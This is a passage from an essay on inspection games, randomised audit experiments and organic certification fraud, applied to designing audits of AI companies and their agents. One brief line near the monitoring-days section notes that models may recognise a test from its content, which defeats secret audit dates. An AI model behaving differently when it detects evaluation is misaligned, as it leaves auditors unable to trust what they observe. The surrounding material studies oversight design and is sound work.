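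Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied in 1992, as Franckx recounts, that Tsebelis's result depends on two assumptions: both sides face an all-or-nothing choice, and the police cannot commit to a policy. Franckx lets the potential violator choose among several levels of spending on compliance. Small changes in the fines then leave the violation rate unchanged, but large ones can change which levels the violator chooses. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings mainly from British research, found that the severity of punishment may affect offending, but that rewarding people who obey the law reduced it more reliably.

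### Announcing the inspection rate

The result changes most if the auditor can announce an inspection rate in advance and be trusted to keep to it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that the company then complies if the announced rate is high enough. In the example above, the company is indifferent between complying and cheating at a rate of 10 per cent, so a careful auditor would announce slightly more. The auditor's expected loss falls from 2 to about 0.1, which is only the cost of the inspections, and the company does no worse than before.

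A higher penalty is useful again once the auditor commits to an announced inspection rate. If the penalty doubles, a rate of just over 5 per cent is enough to secure compliance, so the auditor needs only half as many inspections.

But announcing too low a rate does harm. If the auditor in the example commits to a 9 per cent audit rate, the company's best response is to violate every time, whereas it violated 20 per cent of the time when neither side could commit. An AI auditor who announces a 1 per cent sample might only tell companies that cheating is safe, unless the penalties are very large or the companies' own monitoring provides most of the deterrence.

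If the auditor can't afford the necessary inspection rate everywhere, it may be better to concentrate the inspections. With a budget for 5 per cent and a threshold of just over 10 per cent, spreading inspections evenly deters nobody. Announcing the higher rate for nearly half of the companies, chosen at random each year, would make those companies comply. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that short periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for several possible police objectives, and they find support for their theory in Belgian police data on speeding.

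Commitment is difficult because once every company complies, each inspection looks like wasted money and the auditor is tempted to skip it. Von Stengel's solution is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities others can verify and whose result the auditor must follow. Law can also enforce the commitment, as with the EU's 5 per cent rule, which binds certifiers even if they expect to find nothing.

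A fixed number of visits creates another problem if the company can count them. Suppose an auditor has one visit a year and can detect only violations that happen in the month of the visit, and that a detected violation leaves the company with a net loss nine times what it would have gained. In von Stengel's solution, the auditor visits in each of the first 11 months with probability 1 in 21 (about 5 per cent), and in December with probability 10 in 21 (about 48 per cent). The company complies until the visit and violates every month afterwards. On average, it has about three months to cheat safely.

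Von Stengel suggests agreeing on an overall inspection frequency and using a public random device, instead of fixing the number of visits. The company would then never know that no inspections remained. Complete logs would help an AI auditor even more, because the next visit could still uncover a violation committed since the previous one.

An enforcer can also commit too rigidly. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses the trade-off between commitment and flexibility when an enforcer cannot specify in advance how to respond to every situation. For example, an AI auditor that had promised to spend all its time on random inspections could not follow up a warning from an employee. It could instead commit to a minimum rate of random inspections and keep some time in reserve.

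False alarms also make deterrence harder. Suppose the auditor recognises 80 per cent of violations but also wrongly reports violations in 5 per cent of the clean deployments it inspects. Because compliant operators are sometimes penalised too, cheating raises the chance of a penalty after an inspection by only 75 percentage points. With a 1 per cent sample, the penalty must therefore be 133 times the gain from cheating instead of 125. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study inspectors who can raise false alarms and who announce their procedures in advance. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies.

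### How often to inspect organic farms

Lippert, Zorn and Dabbert (2016), in *Optimizing Inspection Strategies to Enforce Organic Farming Standards*, applied Becker's approach to organic farming. Their farmers hold individual certificates, so the model has no internal control system. A farmer breaks a rule if:

C > P(detected) × P(punished if detected) × (F + L)

C is what the farmer saves by breaking the rule, F is the fine, and L is the present value of the future profits the farmer would lose by being shut out of the organic market. L, the farmer's own reputation loss, can deter cheating even without a fine.

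Lippert and colleagues simulated 500 farms, of which 200 always follow the rule and 300 cheat if it pays. Following the rule costs €800 on average, an offender loses about €1,600 in future profits, and each inspection costs €200. They looked for the inspection rate that minimised the combined cost of environmental damage and inspections, less any income from fines. The figures are plausible assumptions rather than measurements, and the simulation assumes that inspections detect every violation on the farms inspected.

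| Scenario | Best inspection rate | Farms still cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No fine | about 74% | 18 to 30 |
| Fine of €2,400 | about 25% | about 60 |
| Same fine, but compliance costs €1,200 | about 34% | about 77 |
| Same fine, and undetected cheating can cause a scandal | 37% to 42% | none |

Becker's condition explains most of the difference between the first two rows. Without a fine, the average farmer stops cheating when the risk of detection reaches €800 / €1,600, or 50 per cent. With the fine, the threshold falls to €800 / €4,000, or 20 per cent. The best rates are higher than these thresholds because some farmers save more than €800 by cheating.

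The fine makes it optimal to tolerate more cheating, partly because Lippert and colleagues subtract fine revenue when they calculate the damage. They acknowledge that a fine only transfers money and does not benefit society. A regulator that ignored this revenue would probably want more inspections.

In the last scenario, cheating can also damage the reputation of the whole organic sector. If 50 cheating farms escape detection, the scandal destroys the regional organic market for a year, costing €7.5 million. It is then worth inspecting enough farms that no farmer has a reason to cheat. Inspectors still do not need to visit every farm, because the threat of inspection deters the rest.

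These rates are far higher than the share of farms that external auditors visit in group certification. If an external auditor visited 1 per cent of the farms and recognised 80 per cent of violations, a farmer in the model would save €800 by cheating and expect to lose only €32, including the fine. For these farmers, an internal control system that visited everyone would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

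Reputation deters only sellers who intend to stay in the market. Lippert and colleagues exclude "hit and run" sellers, who pass off ordinary produce as organic and then disappear. These sellers have no future organic profits to lose, so L is zero. High organic prices raise L, which makes established farmers more careful, but they also attract anonymous traders who plan to cheat once. Heavy fines also have a drawback, since they may keep farmers who fear a false accusation out of the organic market.

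Lippert and colleagues also found that inspections are easier to plan for farmers with similar compliance costs, because a small increase in the inspection rate near the threshold then leads most of them to comply at once. An AI auditor could group companies or deployments by compliance cost and set a rate for each group. A payment agent with expensive checks may need more inspections than a chatbot with cheap ones, even if neither has broken a rule before.

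### Who is deterred in an AI deployment

Penalties can deter the developer that trains a model, the company that deploys it, and the people who make decisions at both. The developer can change the model's training, and the deploying company can restrict permissions, pay for better monitoring or switch the system off. If a fault comes from the model, penalising only the deploying company works indirectly, by giving it a reason to choose another model or demand a fix. If the deploying company granted too many permissions, penalising the developer may have no effect.

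The person in a company who takes a risk often does not bear the penalty for it. A product manager may earn a bonus for launching an agent a month early, while the company pays the fine two years later. The company has the same problem with its managers as a farm group has with its members, and it could respond by delaying bonuses or letting a separate team block the launch.

The reputation term in Lippert and colleagues' model suggests that companies with many long-term customers have the most to lose from a public finding of cheating. A company close to bankruptcy, or one that sells an agent under a temporary name, resembles the hit-and-run seller. A voluntary commitment with no penalty deters cheating only through the possible loss of business, so it has little force if auditors' findings stay secret.

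Many AI violations will probably be accidents rather than deliberate cheating. The theory can still apply, because Lippert and colleagues count the effort of learning the rules as part of the cost of compliance, and a careless farmer avoids that effort. A company that expects penalties for its agents' mistakes similarly has a reason to spend more on preventing them. But if nobody knows how to prevent a particular fault, a larger penalty cannot make the agents safer, though it may lead the company not to deploy them.

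These theories do not establish whether penalties can deter an AI model, because they describe people and organisations that stand to lose something and change their behaviour to avoid it. The company pays the fine and loses the certificate, but Becker's condition does not show that ending a session or suspending a deployment is a loss to the model. A developer can correct a model by retraining it after an audit finds a violation, but this does not show that the threat of an audit would have deterred it. Researchers would have to test whether a model behaves differently when it has information about inspections. Without such evidence, an auditor who announces an inspection rate can expect it to influence the company, but cannot assume that it will influence the agents directly.

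## Field experiments on audits and compliance

Becker's condition predicts that people break fewer rules when detection becomes more likely. Ordinary inspection records are a poor test of this because inspectors tend to visit places they already suspect, and because more inspections can turn up more violations even while the actual number is falling. Researchers can remove the first problem by assigning audits at random, and a few have also removed the second by measuring violations independently of the auditors.

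### Making an audit certain

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected team bought the materials, hired workers and built the road, and its members could steal by claiming for more than they had used.

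The government's audit agency normally examined about 4 per cent of these projects. Olken randomly chose 283 of the villages to be told, before construction started, that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting. The other 325 kept the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit. He assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials in the comparison villages might have behaved better if they knew that auditors were coming to the next village.

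To measure theft, Olken sent his own engineers to dig ten small holes in each finished road and calculate how much material it contained. Surveyors collected prices from local suppliers and asked workers what the project had paid them. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost, then subtracted that estimate from what the village claimed to have spent to find the missing money. Honest builders also lose some sand and rock, so the researchers built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

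In villages with the usual audit risk, about 28 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19 per cent where an audit was certain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points across his estimates, roughly 30 per cent of the original level. The lowest estimate was just under five points, which could be due to chance.

The threat of an audit seems to have produced most of the improvement. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than villages audited only after the engineers had measured the road.

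Even so, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90 per cent of villages, but usually in the paperwork. Half the villages had not kept the daily spending ledger properly, and 38 per cent had not followed the purchasing rules. A missing receipt is suspicious but does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Villages were therefore certain to be audited but much less likely to be penalised. The audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose. Missing spending there fell to about 6 per cent.

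Olken thinks officials may also have replaced some of the theft with favours to their families. The auditors did not check whom the project hired. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Overall, about 30 per cent of households had someone working on it. Olken acknowledges that relatives might simply have been more reliable workers. An AI company could similarly move risky work into tools that its certificate does not cover.

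Olken also tested whether residents could monitor the projects in place of auditors. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the builders accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, by 14 to 22 percentage points, probably because workers came to defend their own pay, while nobody had the same personal interest in the quantity of gravel. Customers of an AI company may likewise notice when an agent overcharges them, but they have little reason to look for harm to anyone else.

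### Past audits and announced audits

Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal funds. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* counts 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so some were audited more than once. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, dates the study to 2006–2013 in its summary, *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

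*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that an earlier audit in a Brazilian town reduced later corruption by 8 per cent of its existing level, a much smaller effect than the reduction of eight percentage points in Indonesia. The two studies also tested different things, because the Indonesian villages knew that an audit was coming, whereas the Brazilian towns that had already been audited did not know whether the lottery would pick them again.

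An earlier audit also made later legal action 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of politicians' choices to the data and concluded that most of the reduction came from politicians seeing a greater threat of adverse consequences other than losing an election. As in Indonesia, the audits seem to have deterred people mainly through what might happen to them afterwards.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes a larger experiment with Danish taxpayers. The sample had 42,784 people, according to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*. Tax officials thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

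The audits showed that cheating depended heavily on who had reported the income. An earlier version of the paper, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3 per cent for income that third parties, such as employers, had reported to the tax authority, and 37 per cent for income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties reported 95 per cent of income, so these rates imply that people evaded tax on only about 2 per cent overall. Danes seem to have paid mostly because they had little opportunity to cheat.

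Kleven and colleagues found that people who had been audited had substantially higher self-reported income the following year. Letters warning of a possible audit also increased self-reported income, and had more effect when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This supports announcing an inspection rate, provided the rate is high.

For an AI auditor, the company's own logs are like self-reported income. If an agent makes a payment, the bank has a separate record of it, and the company would gain little by altering its log. But many of an agent's actions, such as opening a confidential file on the company's own servers, leave no record with anyone else. Third-party records would probably cover a much smaller share of an agent's actions than the 95 per cent of income they covered in Denmark.

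### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these auditors worked for a government. In most private audit markets, the organisation under audit chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

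The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had required yearly outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified members and had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

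But a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor, and the low prices suggest that many did. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the usual system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

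- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid for accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

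Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise back-checks at plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Back-check readings within the legal limit | 56% | about 61% |
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | 84% | about 67% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
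| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in auditors' reports than in the back-checks. The reform reduced this gap by about 80 per cent, to roughly five points. The usual auditors failed to report around 65 per cent of readings over the limit, compared with around 14 per cent for auditors under the reform.

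For dust from boiler chimneys, nearly three-quarters of the usual auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention. Back-check readings at the same plants were much more spread out, and 59 per cent of them were over the limit.

The auditors probably caused most of the gap. Plants might have contributed by running their filters harder when the auditor came, since they knew the dates of their audits but not of the back-checks. But plants under the reform also knew their audit dates, and their auditors' readings came close to the back-checks.

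The reform changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings across the two systems, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to fall within the limit under the reformed rules.

Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of each change, because every treated plant got all of them together. Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay and back-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when accuracy pay began, and under the usual system, audit firms reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of the plants they had audited. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent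 the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still win business if auditors were not randomly assigned.

Plants then polluted less under the reform. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Among those not in a separate inspection experiment, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform. The reduction was clear for water pollution but not for air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

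Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because an honest report was a serious threat only to the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a formal closure warning or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so in under 10 per cent.

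Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. About three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, although the law threatened them with closure, and better auditors do not help if the worst offenders are among the plants that avoid audits.

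This experiment is the closest of these to group certification. The auditors visited every participating plant, as internal inspectors visit every farm, and the back-checkers repeated a sample of their work. Sampling was effective partly because each auditor had many chances to be caught. A team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20 per cent chance of a back-check, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one. An AI monitor judges far more than 15 sessions, so re-inspecting a small share of them could reveal a consistent bias in its judgements.

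Ghanem and Al-Bander's model comparing audit arrangements favoured changing the auditor's AI model over hiring an outside firm. The Gujarat result adds to this comparison because the auditors there were already outsiders, and most of their reports were unreliable while the plants paid them. An AI company that picks and pays its own auditor would create the same conflict of interest, even if the auditor used a different AI model.

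### Why extra inspections achieved little

During the audit experiment, the same researchers and regulator tested whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. J-PAL's design summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, describes a sample of 960 plants in three districts of Gujarat. Each of the 481 treated plants was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 per cent chance of another in each later quarter, an average of about three a year. The regulator could not choose which treated plants received the added inspections.

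In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that treated plants complied only slightly more than the others, even though they were inspected more than twice as often. The researchers suspect that the random inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Many of the random inspections went to plants that were within the pollution limit or only a little above it, and the regulator seldom punished small breaches severely.

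Duflo and colleagues used a model fitted to the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

This is an argument for choosing many AI inspections by risk if the aim is to change behaviour, alongside the random inspections needed for estimates. However, the regulator in Gujarat had years of dealings with these plants to guide it, while an AI auditor in its first year would know much less and might choose badly.

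The result also limits what we can expect from cheaper inspections. If AI tools let an auditor read twice as many sessions, but most findings are minor and lead only to a warning letter, companies may change very little.

### When everyone knows the monitoring days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures fine particles in the air to decide whether each county meets national standards. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. To save money, many monitoring sites take a reading only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

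Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite images to compare pollution around 1,193 monitoring sites on the one day in six when it was monitored and the five when it was not. Although this was not an experiment, the six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, and neither the weather nor ordinary business follows it. Any regular difference between monitored and unmonitored days is therefore likely to come from the monitoring.

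Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no six-day pattern around sites that took readings every day. When a site that took readings every sixth day closed, the pattern disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days, and had not simply moved the same pollution to other days.

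The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual standard. There was no gap when the air had recently been clean. People seem to have made the effort mainly when a bad reading could have made the county lose its good standing.

Local governments may have helped to organise this. When they expect bad air, they can issue public warnings that ask residents to drive less and use less energy. Zou found that they were about 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That difference accounts for only around 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings cannot be the whole explanation. Large gaps were also more likely in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can change their output more easily.

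Doubling the frequency appears to have removed most of the problem. Around sites that took readings one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3 per cent, and Zou could not distinguish it from zero. However, he found signs of the same behaviour at those sites that were far from any daily monitor. Daily readings cost about $41,000 a year per site, against $21,000 for one day in six.

The satellite passes only once each morning and measures the whole column of air, not just the air at ground level. Those limits make the size of the gap less certain, but they do not explain why the gap would follow the EPA's calendar.

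Local officials can also affect the record by not taking a reading. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for this. They check whether a local government's monitors were more likely to miss readings when it had issued a pollution warning, which is evidence that it expected bad air. An auditor of an AI company could similarly check whether gaps in the company's logs tend to coincide with risky events, such as a model launch or a rise in customer complaints.

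If an AI company knew its auditor would examine sessions from the first week of March, it could tighten its agents' permissions that week and loosen them afterwards. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the dates after the year has ended. Keeping the dates secret may be less useful against models that recognise a test from its content.

### How far the results apply to AI companies

The experiments in Gujarat make a reasonable case that an AI regulator with a limited budget should change who hires the auditor before paying for more inspections. Extra inspections did little, while the audit reform removed most of the false reports and reduced pollution. The comparison is inexact because the reform affected how auditors reported, while the inspection experiment affected how often officials visited. But a regulator that receives false reports will not know which companies to punish, however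 many audits it orders.

The inspection rates in these studies were also much higher than an external AI auditor could probably manage. Every treated village in Indonesia faced an audit, and in Gujarat the back-checkers repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings. An auditor who inspects 100 of 10,000 deployments reaches 1 per cent. The experiments therefore support using a small external sample mainly to check the people or systems that inspect everything. They provide little evidence on whether it would directly deter individual deployment teams.

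Even with similar rates, the effects on AI companies could be larger or smaller. Violations were very common in these studies. More than a quarter of the road money was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and over 40 per cent of pollution readings in Gujarat exceeded the limit. If only one AI deployment in a thousand breaks the rules, even a large proportional improvement would prevent few violations and be hard to measure.

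The village officials and plant managers often knew they were breaking the rules and could stop if the risk became too great. An AI company may not know that its agents leak data. The threat of an audit might make the company search harder for leaks, but an effect measured on deliberate theft is a poor guide to how many accidents the company would prevent.

The penalties differ as well. Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants in the year before the study, so an honest report could lead to a plant being shut down. Losing an AI certificate would be as serious a threat only if customers or regulators refused to deal with companies that lost it. Large AI companies may also have more lawyers, money and political influence than a textile plant, and could contest a finding for years.

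Copying the Gujarat reform would also require enough auditors. Dozens of audit firms worked there, and more volunteered for the new scheme than it could use. Random assignment would achieve less if only two or three firms could audit advanced AI systems, and less still if those firms depended on the same few AI companies for other work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. That would probably suit AI companies, but would also give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

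Finally, the engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's measurement by repeating it with the same equipment, but two careful reviewers can disagree about whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions. If an AI audit scheme paid auditors for agreeing with a back-check, they might learn to predict the back-checker's opinion instead of reporting what they found. Paying for accuracy would be safer for violations with a clear factual test, such as whether an agent sent a customer's file to an outside address.

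## Documented failures of group certification

In Gujarat, the outside auditors were the main problem. In group certification, internal inspectors can fail too, and so can the documents that support an organic claim from farm to buyer. The best-documented failures come from a soya and fruit group in Togo and from organic cotton in India. The evidence from Togo is a detailed official audit, while the evidence from India combines official findings with allegations that remain unproven.

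### A soya and fruit group in Togo

The European Commission's *Final Report of an Audit* (2022) concerns a certifier with a single client in Togo, a group of more than 5,000 farmers. The group held one certificate but ran two internal control systems, one for soya and one for fruit, mainly pineapples. The Commission's auditors visited the certifier's headquarters in March 2019 and accompanied its inspectors to the farms that November.

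The certifier already knew that the internal control systems had serious problems. Its inspection in November 2018 had found 25 major faults in the soya project and 10 in the fruit project. The faults included the use of forbidden pesticides, farms that the group had not properly described or located, and poor yield estimates. Later inspections found undeclared fields and badly trained internal inspectors.

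The group claimed that its soya fields yielded one tonne per hectare more than the certifier's research supported. On 1,000 hectares, an error of that size would let a group buy 1,000 tonnes of ordinary soya and sell it as organic without exceeding its stated capacity. The Commission did not report that this group had done so, and the group accepted the lower figure. The avocado estimates were also unrealistic. Fire had destroyed many of the trees in the plantation that the inspectors visited.

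Better inspections, rather than more inspections, seem to have exposed these problems. The European Commission found signs that the certifier's checks had become more thorough since 2018, but did not mention any increase in the number of farms visited. In 2017, the certifier had also learned that pineapple growers were using calcium carbide, a forbidden chemical, to make their plants flower, but only after it replaced an inspector.

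The certifier's policy capped the sample at 71 farms, the square root of 5,000, for any group with more than 5,000 members. EU guidelines called for multiplying the sample, normally by 1.4 in a high-risk group and by three if the internal control system was seriously unreliable. The certifier should therefore have visited 99 soya farms, or possibly 213, but it made no adjustment, even after suspending the soya project. The missing multiplier reduced the sample much more than the cap did, since the square root for a group of 6,000 is only 78.

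A larger sample would have helped to find rare violations and to measure how common the known ones were. But if 3 per cent of farmers broke a rule, 71 random visits had about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one violator. By the end of 2018, the greater difficulty was getting the group to correct what the certifier had found.

The certifier approved a correction plan in February 2019. When the certifier returned in August, the group had fully corrected none of the 25 soya faults and only four of the ten fruit faults. The certifier then suspended the certificate, but soon lifted the suspension for fruit after assessing a new plan. In November the group had still not made many of the promised corrections, and the certifier recorded 19 major faults for soya and eight for fruit. By mid-February 2020 it considered all of them closed or adequately addressed, subject to a check at the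 next inspection.

Group certification relies on the group correcting the faults that the certifier finds. In this case, the group kept its certificate for nine months after the certifier had found 25 major faults in one of its internal control systems. An AI scheme would need to set a deadline for each correction and re-inspect the company before restoring its certificate, because a company can write a convincing plan and not carry it out.

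The certifier also lost control of its sample. Its procedure was to choose about three-quarters of the farms by risk and the rest at random. During the November inspection, 17 of the risk-based choices were replaced by farms close to others on the route, and the group itself replaced four of the 13 farms drawn at random. The group also received 24 hours' notice of which farms the inspectors would visit, so that the farmers would be there. The certifier said this gave the group little opportunity to clean up. That is probably true of a field, but a farmer could empty a storeroom in that time.

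If the auditee can replace units in a random sample, the detection formula no longer applies, because the units with the worst violations may be the ones replaced. An AI company could do the same by telling the auditor that a sampled deployment was temporarily unavailable and offering another.

The certifier argued that the farms were so similar that choosing them by risk added little. Most of the serious faults in earlier inspections had appeared on randomly chosen farms. The European Commission accepted that this made the departure from the procedure less harmful. However, most of the certifier's risk factors came from the group's own farmer list, and the inspections had shown that the group's farm data were unreliable, so the risk ratings may simply have been poor. An AI auditor who used a company's own register to choose deployments by risk would also depend on the company's data.

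The group tested its soya before export, found pesticide residues in some consignments and sold those as conventional without telling the certifier. The certifier's inspectors discovered the test results in August 2019 when they checked the group's records, but the problem would have been hard to find on any farm. The internal control system had kept the contaminated soya off the organic market, but the group had concealed evidence of a problem on its farms and had not found the cause.

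Corporacion Agricola Banagreen, an Ecuadorian producer group, agreed to a stricter reporting duty in one of USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* (2025). It must tell its certifier within three business days when it penalises a farmer over residues, and include the test results. The settlement is not a finding of fraud. A similar duty for AI companies would require them to report violations that their monitors caught and their staff corrected, because repeated corrections may point to an underlying fault that nobody has fixed.

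The certifier's accreditation body, which is supposed to check the certifier's work, had never inspected it in Togo because the certifier had only one client there. Despite these problems, the Commission concluded that the certifier's inspections gave a "mostly satisfactory basis" for judging the internal control systems.

### How groups pass off ordinary crops as organic

Experts interviewed by Meinshausen and colleagues described several methods of fraud specific to group certification. These are not documented cases, and the interviews do not show how often groups use each method. The table lists each method with checks that might expose it.

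| Method | What an inspector would see on a real member's farm | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented farms, or past members who never supplied anything | Nothing wrong | Visiting farms drawn from the full list, with no substitutes |
| Inflated farm sizes or yields | Possibly an implausible figure | Measuring plots and surveying yields independently |
| Correct farm records but false group totals | Nothing wrong | Adding up the farm records again |
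| Delivery records written after the purchase | Possibly a receipt that the farmer does not recognise | Comparing receipts with bank or transport records |
| One farm registered with several groups | Nothing wrong | Comparing farm locations across groups |

A larger sample can help find invented farms. If a group of 2,000 has made up 100 of its members, a random sample of 45 names has about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if the group can say that a sampled farmer is travelling and offer a neighbour instead, the inspectors may never discover an invented farm, however many names they draw.

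Inspecting every farm can still miss a false total. For example, if 400 farmers each harvest one tonne and record it accurately, but the group's summary claims 600 tonnes, an inspector who visited every farm would find nothing wrong at any of them. Adding up the farmers' records would reveal the false total.

Records written afterwards are harder to expose. A group can buy a crop wherever it is cheap and then write a complete set of documents for that quantity, including a receipt for each certified farmer. These documents agree because the same people wrote them all to match. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the group did not write, such as bank records of payments to the farmers.

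Fraud can also happen without the group's managers planning it. A farmer may sell a relative's crop as organic, and a buying officer on commission may accept anything that helps meet a quota. Some officers may believe all the farmers in the area are practically organic anyway. The experts considered the risk especially high when demand is strong and certified farmers have already sold most of their harvest elsewhere.

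### Forged certificates for Indian cotton

Organic cotton passes from the farm to a gin, where machines separate the fibre from the seed, and then to spinners and clothing makers. Each sale comes with a transaction certificate that lists the buyer, seller and quantity. The Global Organic Textile Standard (GOTS) sets rules for the stages after harvest. For Indian farms, it relied on the government's certification system, which the export authority APEDA runs.

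In October 2020, GOTS (2020) announced that fraudsters had forged transaction certificates on APEDA's templates. The QR codes on the forgeries led to a copy of APEDA's website, so buyers who scanned them would see what looked like official confirmation. GOTS said it knew of 20,000 tonnes of fake material, but not how much had reached shoppers. Its accreditation body had found the forgeries during routine surveillance audits that GOTS experts attended.

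GOTS had assumed that a certificate bearing APEDA's name came from a real certified farm. Inspecting more farms could not have exposed the forgeries, because the forgers did not need a farm. GOTS banned 11 companies, ended its contract with one certifier and began its own checks of every incoming certificate for raw organic material.

KNN India reports that GOTS later banned five more companies, two of which had used the same trick, submitting forged certificates with QR codes that led to a fake website. According to texfash's *Global Organic Textiles Standards Bans 5 Indian Firms for Faking Documents*, a routine review in two other cases led investigators to a shipping company that did not exist, and the goods it had supposedly carried had never moved. A forged document is easier to expose if it names a third party whose existence someone can check.

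### Unannounced audits and disputed claims in India

The Indian government has confirmed failures closer to the farm. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *Fake Groups of Organic Cotton Growers in Madhya Pradesh* (2024), a written answer to parliament, says that APEDA learned of malpractice in cotton certification from media reports in early July 2024. Unannounced audits in July and August found what the ministry calls severe non-compliances. The authorities suspended one certifier for a year, terminated one grower group and filed a criminal complaint against the group's manager. Police were still investigating in December.

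The ministry did not say what the group had claimed or what the auditors saw, so it is unclear exactly which check failed. But neither the internal control system nor the certifier's annual audit had led to the group's removal before the unannounced audits.

Some certifiers may have done almost no checking. An official inspection of another Indian certifier found no records on the cotton groups it had registered, according to Krishi Jagran's *Organic Certification Standards in India Under Scrutiny*. The certifier reportedly had supporting documents for only 50 of the 900 transaction certificates it had issued. A cotton trader told the magazine that the groups had moved there after APEDA stopped their previous certifier. If that is true, penalising a certifier did little to deter its clients, because they could switch to another.

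In July 2025, Digvijaya Singh, the opposition politician who had put the question to parliament, alleged that sellers had passed off ordinary cotton as organic in a fraud worth about 2.1 trillion rupees (The Week, *Congress seeks court-monitored CBI probe into organic cotton 'scam' in MP*, 2025). He said that India had about 6,046 internal control systems, each covering 25 to 500 organic cotton farmers.

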